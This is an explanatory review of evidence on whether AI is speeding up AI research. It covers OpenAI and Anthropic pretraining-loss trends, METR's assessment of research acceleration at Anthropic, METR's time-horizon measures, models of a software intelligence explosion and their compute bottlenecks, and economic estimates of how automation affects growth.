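*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum user gw, argues for an explanation based on a backlog of research. In this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved those problems, it could apply the improvements its staff had found in the meantime and use computing power that it had not been able to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default unless another explanation proves better.

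The published losses fit this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz points out that they barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and start to improve again with GPT-5.3. If the gains since February had been accumulating since early 2024, it would be fairer to spread them over the whole period. Loss would then have fallen by about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate rather than seven times.

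The timing is also evidence against AI having caused the first drop. A large pretraining run takes about three or four months, so a model that appeared in February or March 2026 used methods that researchers mostly settled on in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. AI could have contributed more to models that appeared later in the year.

Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of the date. If the new models fell on the same curve as the old ones, more compute would explain the break. If they had lower losses for the same compute, OpenAI must have found better methods. Learning whether people or AI found them would require OpenAI's records of who proposed and tested each improvement, and when.

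Nine months is too short to tell which explanation is right, but future models will provide another test. If the improvements come from a backlog, it will run out, and loss should soon fall more slowly again. If AI is finding them, loss should keep falling quickly, and perhaps faster still as the AI gets better.

OpenAI's progress can also be compared with that of other companies, whose researchers also use AI agents but may not have had the same backlog. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR finds that these losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different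 test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Anthropic's milder break suggests that much of OpenAI's break came from catching up. But loss fell faster at both companies, so the two breaks may have a common cause, which could be AI agents or simply more computing power.

### Why test scores show no such break

If OpenAI's research had become seven times as fast, its models should also have started to improve much faster on capability tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and METR has a similar index. According to Techkoll, neither index's trend changed when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

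One reason is that loss doesn't measure the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress with almost no change in loss.

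Ivanov measured this effect across the 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. For models with the same pretraining loss, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best score among downloadable models rose by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%, allowing for statistical error) came from something other than lower loss.

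In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers propose an explanation for the mismatch at OpenAI. Models can reason by writing many tokens before they answer, and some use those tokens better than others. Until 2026, OpenAI's models improved mainly in how well they used these tokens, while their pretraining loss stayed nearly flat. Then pretraining began to improve quickly. If gains from reasoning slowed as gains from pretraining sped up, overall progress could have continued at a steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports.

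If the hypothesis is right, the fall in loss shows that OpenAI got better at pretraining in 2026, but not that its research as a whole sped up. The indices could also have missed an acceleration. The forum user dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that people write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, which might make progress look steadier than it is.

### An outside look at Anthropic

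The most direct attempt to measure AI's contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

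METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

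When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster. But Anthropic may also tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but it found no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. If the guess is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.7. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, the multiplier from AI is about 1.3.

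METR found that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but hiring might. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mention hiring, including one who calls it the biggest factor. In the idea production function, a staff that keeps growing at its old rate sustains only a steady pace of progress in the long run, so hiring explains a lasting acceleration best if staff growth has sped up.

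The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's capability scores also began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that acceleration. Anthropic's scores show no acceleration in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from this training a year later.

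Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the link between the earlier acceleration and the new kind of training. Progress sped up on most of its measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on a set of unusual machine-learning problems where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting.

This explanation would account for a single change in Anthropic's pace, but not for a pace that keeps rising. dprkay fitted several other lines to METR's data and suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. That pattern would fit a growing contribution from AI better than a one-time change in training. But dprkay warns that the error bars are very large and that a single straight line might fit the true scores.

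METR's judgement deserves more weight than these outside analyses because its staff saw evidence others did not. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%.

Anthropic published a slightly lower estimate in August, saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's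 Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Forecasters also rely on estimates of this kind. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because it estimates that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Because such a forecast depends on an uncertain estimate of the speed-up, it is not separate evidence of one.

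### Three days of AI work for each human day

OpenAI's agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. People still set priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

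If the agents' work were as useful as people's, OpenAI would have four times as much research labour as its staff alone provide. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose labour and computing power each account for half of the inputs, and σ (how easily one replaces the other) is 1. Four times the labour with the same computing power then doubles research effort. With λ (the exponent for duplicated work) at 0.75, discovery is about 1.7 times as fast. If σ is 0.5 instead, discovery is only 1.4 times as fast.

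Agents' work is probably also worth less per day on average. They do the tasks that people can specify clearly, and researchers can give them analyses and experiments that they would not have considered worth their own time. A team that runs twice as many experiments but chooses the extra ones less carefully will learn less than twice as much. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found that programmers' output of code rose far more than their releases.

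OpenAI acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists changed lines of code, experiments and a capability index as research outputs. Only the index measures whether the resulting models are better.

Three days of AI work for each human day is therefore compatible with research going about one and a half times as fast. That ratio is also roughly what we would expect if METR's estimate for Anthropic applied to OpenAI too, although the agreement depends on the assumed shares of labour and computing power.

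### Timing programmers with and without AI

In informal polls, researchers at Anthropic gave very different estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, including some in October as high as 12 times. METR gave these estimates little weight because people had not thought about them for long. An earlier experiment shows how unreliable such impressions can be.

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The experiment used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now.

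METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study which suggests that newer models materially speed up developers. But METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable, because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured.

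Many developers now also run several agents at once. If someone has four agents working on four tasks, each task may take as long as before even though four times as many get done. A trial that times individual tasks would show no gain. METR has been trying other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents keep.

Even a perfect trial would measure only how much faster people finish tasks they already have. Research progress also depends on whether those are the right tasks and on how long people wait for computing power or for a training run to end.

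### Time horizons that outgrow the tests

METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks are mostly in software and machine learning. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early-2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for newer models, or roughly tenfold a year. Tadepalli uses a figure of 131 days, which covers all models since 2023 and lies between the two.

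*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At a doubling time of about four months, an error that large would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

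The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 even an expanded set had few left that the best models couldn't do. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. METR needs longer tasks to continue the series, but timing a person on a month-long task is expensive, even once.

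A longer horizon means researchers can delegate larger pieces of work. The horizon does not measure how much faster research goes, because the test tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result. In their own work, researchers often have to decide what to try and whether a result means anything. In October 2026, METR found that AI systems at Anthropic had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

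## Could AI keep improving itself faster without more chips or people?

New chip factories take years to build, but an AI company can put better software on its existing chips within days. If AI did all the research on AI software, each improvement would get more research out of the same chips, and that research would lead to further improvements. A software intelligence explosion occurs if this loop keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. AI was not yet doing all of this research by late 2026, so the evidence comes mostly from human researchers' progress.

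### The break-even point

As explained earlier, when AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort rises in proportion to S, the useful work that software gets from each chip. Allowing for duplicated work, the equation is

growth rate of S = constant × S^λ × S^(−β) = constant × S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if the returns to software research, r, are above 1. Here r = λ/β, where λ is the exponent for duplicated work and β is idea difficulty.

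Economists can estimate r before AI does any research. When a human research staff grows at a steady rate n, technology grows at λn/β, so r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain why 1 is the threshold. Once a laboratory has doubled its cumulative research, adding another 1% takes twice as much work. If its software efficiency has more than doubled in the meantime, its AI workforce can do that work in less time.

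How quickly progress speeds up or slows down also depends on how much extra AI workers help. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use this formula:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Their central value for p is 0.3, so doubling the number of AI workers makes research 1.23 times as fast. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would at first make progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes about 11 days, and the table uses the formula to calculate what follows.

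| Doublings | Total improvement | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 11 days | 11 days |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 3.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 5.5 months | 12.8 months |
| 40 | 1 trillion-fold | 8.3 months | 4.1 years |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before, and the infinite series of doublings fits into 11 months. An r below 1 rules out such an explosion, but the first year can still be very fast. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 5.3% longer than the one before, yet software doubles about 19 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before automation. The pace doesn't fall back to one doubling every three months until the 41st doubling.

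### How researchers arrive at an r of 1.2

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill list estimates of r of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for image recognition, which has the best data, and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
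| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop increasing | 3 |
| Researchers can't find easy gains by moving to larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because the upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The capability adjustment doubles r and is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, r would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson reviewed much of the same evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give that review's range as 0.5 to 2 after allowing for experiments.

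Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Because software can't improve forever, they assume r falls steadily to zero at some limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, and acceleration ends. In their central estimate, the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, so acceleration ends after training efficiency has improved about 70-fold.

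Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress ten years or more. They measure these years of progress at the recent pace of chips and software combined, so three of them equal six years of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%. Tom Davidson is an author of all three works, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

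### More workers and more kinds of work

If software is measured by a single number, enough weak researchers count as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work each chip yields on those tasks.

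An explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains expand the AI research workforce, much as population growth expands the human one. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the AI workforce doesn't grow, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

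The test for efficiency is the same as before:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort > 1

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles about every 9.0 months and the research staff of leading AI companies about every 9.7 months. Dividing 9.7 by 9.0 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability test compares how fast the human share of the work shrinks with how fast research effort grows:

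capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort) > 1

Nobody publishes a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the human share from METR's time horizons:

1. Rank METR's timed tasks by how long they take people, and count the hours in each. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of all the hours, and tasks longer than eight hours make up 37%.
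2. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. When the horizon grows from four hours to eight, the human share falls from 74% to 37%.
3. Fit a curve to the longest tasks and extend it. This gives the figure mentioned earlier, that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human work.
4. Count only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better software, because the number of chips is fixed. The human share then shrinks by about 69% a year instead of more than 90%.

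With σ (how easily one task replaces another) at 0.61, this gives capability returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The curve depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted it to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon would remove only 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns would then be about 1.4, which is still above 1.

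A model may also reach a longer time horizon without gaining some abilities that research needs. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the horizon could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks METR uses. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and 49% met both tests. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The figure is near half mainly because the estimate of efficiency returns is close to 1.

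That estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. It averages four studies, in which efficiency grew between 9% and 3.2-fold a year. The lowest figure comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of models and found that nearly all the gains from 2012 to 2023 came from methods that work better at larger scale. If the gains depended on training runs getting larger, they might not continue on a fixed number of chips.

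It is also unclear whose research effort to count. Tadepalli uses the staff of leading companies, which has more than doubled each year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If companies learn a lot from each other, the sector's growth may be the better measure, and the same efficiency gains would imply returns of about 4.4. The simulations don't cover this case, because research effort grows by at least 90% a year in all of them.

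*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead describes progress as a series of one-time jumps. Each new AI model quickly finds the improvements within its reach, like a picker who can take apples only up to a certain height. Its returns then diminish, and companies go back to relying on human researchers. Tadepalli notes that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant and so leaves out efficiency. But it shows why a burst of discoveries after a new AI model's release would be weak evidence of lasting acceleration.

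### Chips for experiments

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for AI workers. A company can't always tell in advance whether a new training method will work, so it has to train models to find out. If the number of chips is fixed, more AI workers must share the same computing power for experiments. Tadepalli leaves this problem out of the model and calls it one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

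Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give experiments two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. With these weights, doubling the number of AI workers without adding chips raises research effort by only 26%, and the returns to research (r) fall to a third of what they would otherwise be. Their growth rates give an r of about 0.96 when chips and staff grow together, and about 0.3 when the number of chips is fixed.

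Davidson and Houlden lower r by only a quarter for this reason, from 4 to 3. They argue that more chips have not let companies run more experiments on nearly full-sized models, because the models have grown too. If they had cut r to a third of its value instead, their final estimate would have been about 0.5.

These calculations assume that σ between labour and experiments is 1. If it is lower, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI workers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of this increase implies a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily make up for a shortage of chips.

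But models also became much larger, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of nearly full-sized experiments instead of raw computing power. Although computing power got cheaper, the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them. The estimate of σ becomes −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, so extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

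If σ is above 1, the software loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The high estimate is also uncertain, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

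*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that experiments limit progress less than they seem to. If σ is 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, even unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about six times as fast. Forethought finds a limit below tenfold implausible, because AI workers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop unpromising ones early.

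Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Since both inputs double, it no longer matters how easily one can replace the other, and the test is once again whether r is above 1. This holds only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful as the best models improve.

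Forethought notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer nearly full-sized experiments have been possible over the past decade. Progress did not slow, which is good evidence that the number of these experiments doesn't strictly limit it. But research staff and total computing power were both growing, so this doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

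AI researchers' guesses also suggest that experiments matter less than Ho and Whitfill assume. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for AI 2027 in which researchers said that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their progress by 40%. If experiments had a two-thirds weight and λ were 0.6, the slowdown would be about 60%. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

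### How short can each round get?

If the first doubling takes 11 days, it ends long before a new model could finish pretraining, which now takes three or four months. To fit a three-month run into 11 days on the same chips, a company would have to make training eight times as efficient, which uses up three doublings. Eth and Davidson think companies could keep shortening their training runs this way, because better algorithms have made both training and experiments more efficient.

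Davidson and Houlden test this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. With r at 1.2, the pace doubles after every 20 doublings of software, and using one more doubling to speed up training raises that to 21. The same rule makes progress slow down more gradually once r falls below 1. Overall, the rule hardly changes the results. The chance of compressing ten years of progress into one is 19% with it and 17% without it.

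The length of training runs matters more for the fastest scenarios. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that an explosion in less than ten months is much more plausible if training runs already take a month or less when AI takes over the research. Some improvements, such as running a finished model more efficiently, don't require retraining.

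Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date if this time can't fall below some minimum. If the minimum is a week, AI can complete at most 52 rounds in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. The equation behind the table has no such minimum because it treats improvement as continuous.

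Growth could still accelerate if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord thinks it more plausible that progress would speed up while rounds were getting shorter, then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Even in the steady phase, if AI research went ten times as fast as people could manage alone, it would make a decade of progress every year.

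Nobody knows where software would level off. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning, which by one estimate takes about 10^24 calculations over 30 years. They assume that training an AI able to take over AI research would take 10^28 calculations, so AI could become about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as efficient before it matched people. They guess that it could improve by another four to ten orders of magnitude, partly because people learn from little data and spend much of their time on irrelevant things. Allowing for uncertainty in the comparison with people, they put the total at six to 16 orders of magnitude.

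By comparison, the fastest historical gain they mention is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. If the limit were only three orders of magnitude away, an r that started at 1.2 would drop below 1 once efficiency had roughly tripled.

### The most useful measurement

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. But this ranking covers only the model's inputs, which don't include chips for experiments.

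AI companies could measure both effects at once. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. A company could also vary how much AI labour each team gets while keeping its budget for experiments fixed, then measure how much less computing power the resulting models need for the same tasks. Companies already have enough AI agents to try this. If doubling cumulative research labour at least doubled efficiency without extra chips for experiments, the main objection to a software intelligence explosion would be much weaker. If efficiency rose by only a quarter, the feedback loop would slow down no matter how many AI workers the company could run.

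## Would faster discovery raise economic growth?

A discovery raises output only once someone uses it to produce something. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 has not made any factory more productive, and a new drug does nothing for the economy until patients can take it. Even a useful discovery may improve only one step in making a product. Production, like research, has weak links, so AI's effect on growth depends on how many of them it removes.

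### What automation has already done for growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much of US productivity growth since 1950 came from machines taking over human work. Their model treats production as a large number of essential tasks, each done by people or by machines. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list 100 to 150 tasks for each sector and estimate the share of each task that machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

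Jones and Tonetti use that rate to work out whether people or machines improved. When machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining ones. If σ, which measures how easily one task replaces another, is 0.3, this movement alone would have raised labour's productivity by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. The actual rise was 2.3%, and both figures exclude the gains from longer schooling. People's improvement at each task and all other sources of growth therefore added about nothing combined. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

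A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have averaged about 0.2% a year instead of 1.2%, a loss of 87%. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that further savings on them would have added little to growth. If this is right, a discovery that lets machines do something new raises growth far more than one that improves what they already do.

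The 87% estimate is fragile. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimates, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most growth would have come from other sources. The estimate has also changed. In February 2026, the two economists attributed around half of past economic growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of an online seminar. It seems safer to say that automation mattered a great deal than to give a particular share.

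### Unlimited software for a 2% gain

Suppose that AI could supply unlimited amounts of something that now accounts for a share s of GDP. Jones and Tonetti show that if nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and unlimited software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the gain is less than 1%.

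The same formula gives a larger but still modest gain for office work when σ is 0.3. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work that AI could do without limit. Output is then multiplied by 1.5^0.43, a rise of nearly a fifth. With σ at 0.75, output more than triples, so the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows well.

A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This is one piece of evidence for a low σ, since we would expect the share to fall if cheap computing can't make up for a shortage of other things. But it mostly shows what happens when machines get better at their existing work. AI that takes over new work could raise the share again.

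The formula also holds the amount of all other work fixed, as if the people whose work AI takes over stopped working. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the gain in the office-work example would be 48% instead of 19%. New investment would raise it further. Spread over ten years, a 48% gain would add about four percentage points to annual growth. That is a large increase, but it comes from a one-time rise in the level of output.

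### From 2.5% growth to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti test whether growth could keep accelerating by adding a loop like those described earlier. Output pays for research, research improves machines faster than it improves people, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They set idea difficulty (β) to 3, in line with the US record.

If machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The projections look the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3% of them. After that, growth explodes with full automation, while in the other case it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

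If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always stay human. Weak links therefore delay the explosion by decades but don't prevent it. The simulation starts with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the economy as a whole does not yet behave like the computer industry.

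The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) similarly concludes from Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI's effects on total growth will probably look modest for years, perhaps for a couple of decades. But Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth, which has been about 2% a year for the past 150 years, will accelerate.

Critics think the growth Jones projects is too slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. In Jones's fastest scenario, as Bayesian Investor reports it, growth reaches 13% by 2040, somewhat more than in the March version of the paper.

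The critics have a reasonable case. In the computer industry, machines took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, and engineers usually had to design a machine or program for each one. A general AI model can take on many kinds of work at once. In the simulations, automation speeds up only as the stock of ideas grows, and a β of 3 makes that growth slow. But a better AI model could automate work directly. Davidson and colleagues likewise accept that bottlenecks matter but argue that fast enough automation can overcome them. These arguments don't show that automation will be that fast, only that the computer industry's record is not an upper limit.

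### Fifteen per cent growth with hardly any new ideas

Growth could also rise sharply without faster discovery, if AI did existing work more cheaply. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. Its model, published by the Anthropic Institute, covers the US economy up to the start of 2030. The three scenarios are not forecasts, and the paper assigns them no probabilities.

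| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all the work that people did before, nearly always without a human worker. That work accounts for about 18% of GDP. With σ at 0.5, as in this model, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a gain of at most 22%, even if AI could do an unlimited amount of that work. The scenario produces a larger gain from a much smaller improvement because many displaced workers find other jobs and the stock of machines and buildings grows 56% larger than it otherwise would.

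New ideas contribute very little. By 2030 faster innovation has raised labour productivity by only 0.61%, even in the extreme scenario, for three reasons:

1. The economy spends a set share of GDP on research. If GDP is 32% higher, research effort is also only 32% higher.
2. More effort raises the growth rate of ideas, which is small to begin with. It goes from 1.67% a year to 2.02%.
3. The extra growth needs time to add up. If research effort stayed 32% higher forever, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger, but that takes decades.

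The small contribution from ideas comes mainly from the assumption that AI helps research only as much as it helps the economy in general, and much less from ideas getting harder to find. If research effort instead doubled in mid-2026 and stayed at twice its normal path, ideas would add about 5% to labour productivity by 2030, using the paper's own values for idea difficulty and duplication. A tenfold rise would add more than a third.

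Korinek and colleagues call their result "likely a lower bound" because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. In the model, new ideas make people more productive but don't help AI take over more tasks. The model can represent AI improving itself only through the productivity gains chosen for each scenario. It therefore cannot produce a growth explosion.

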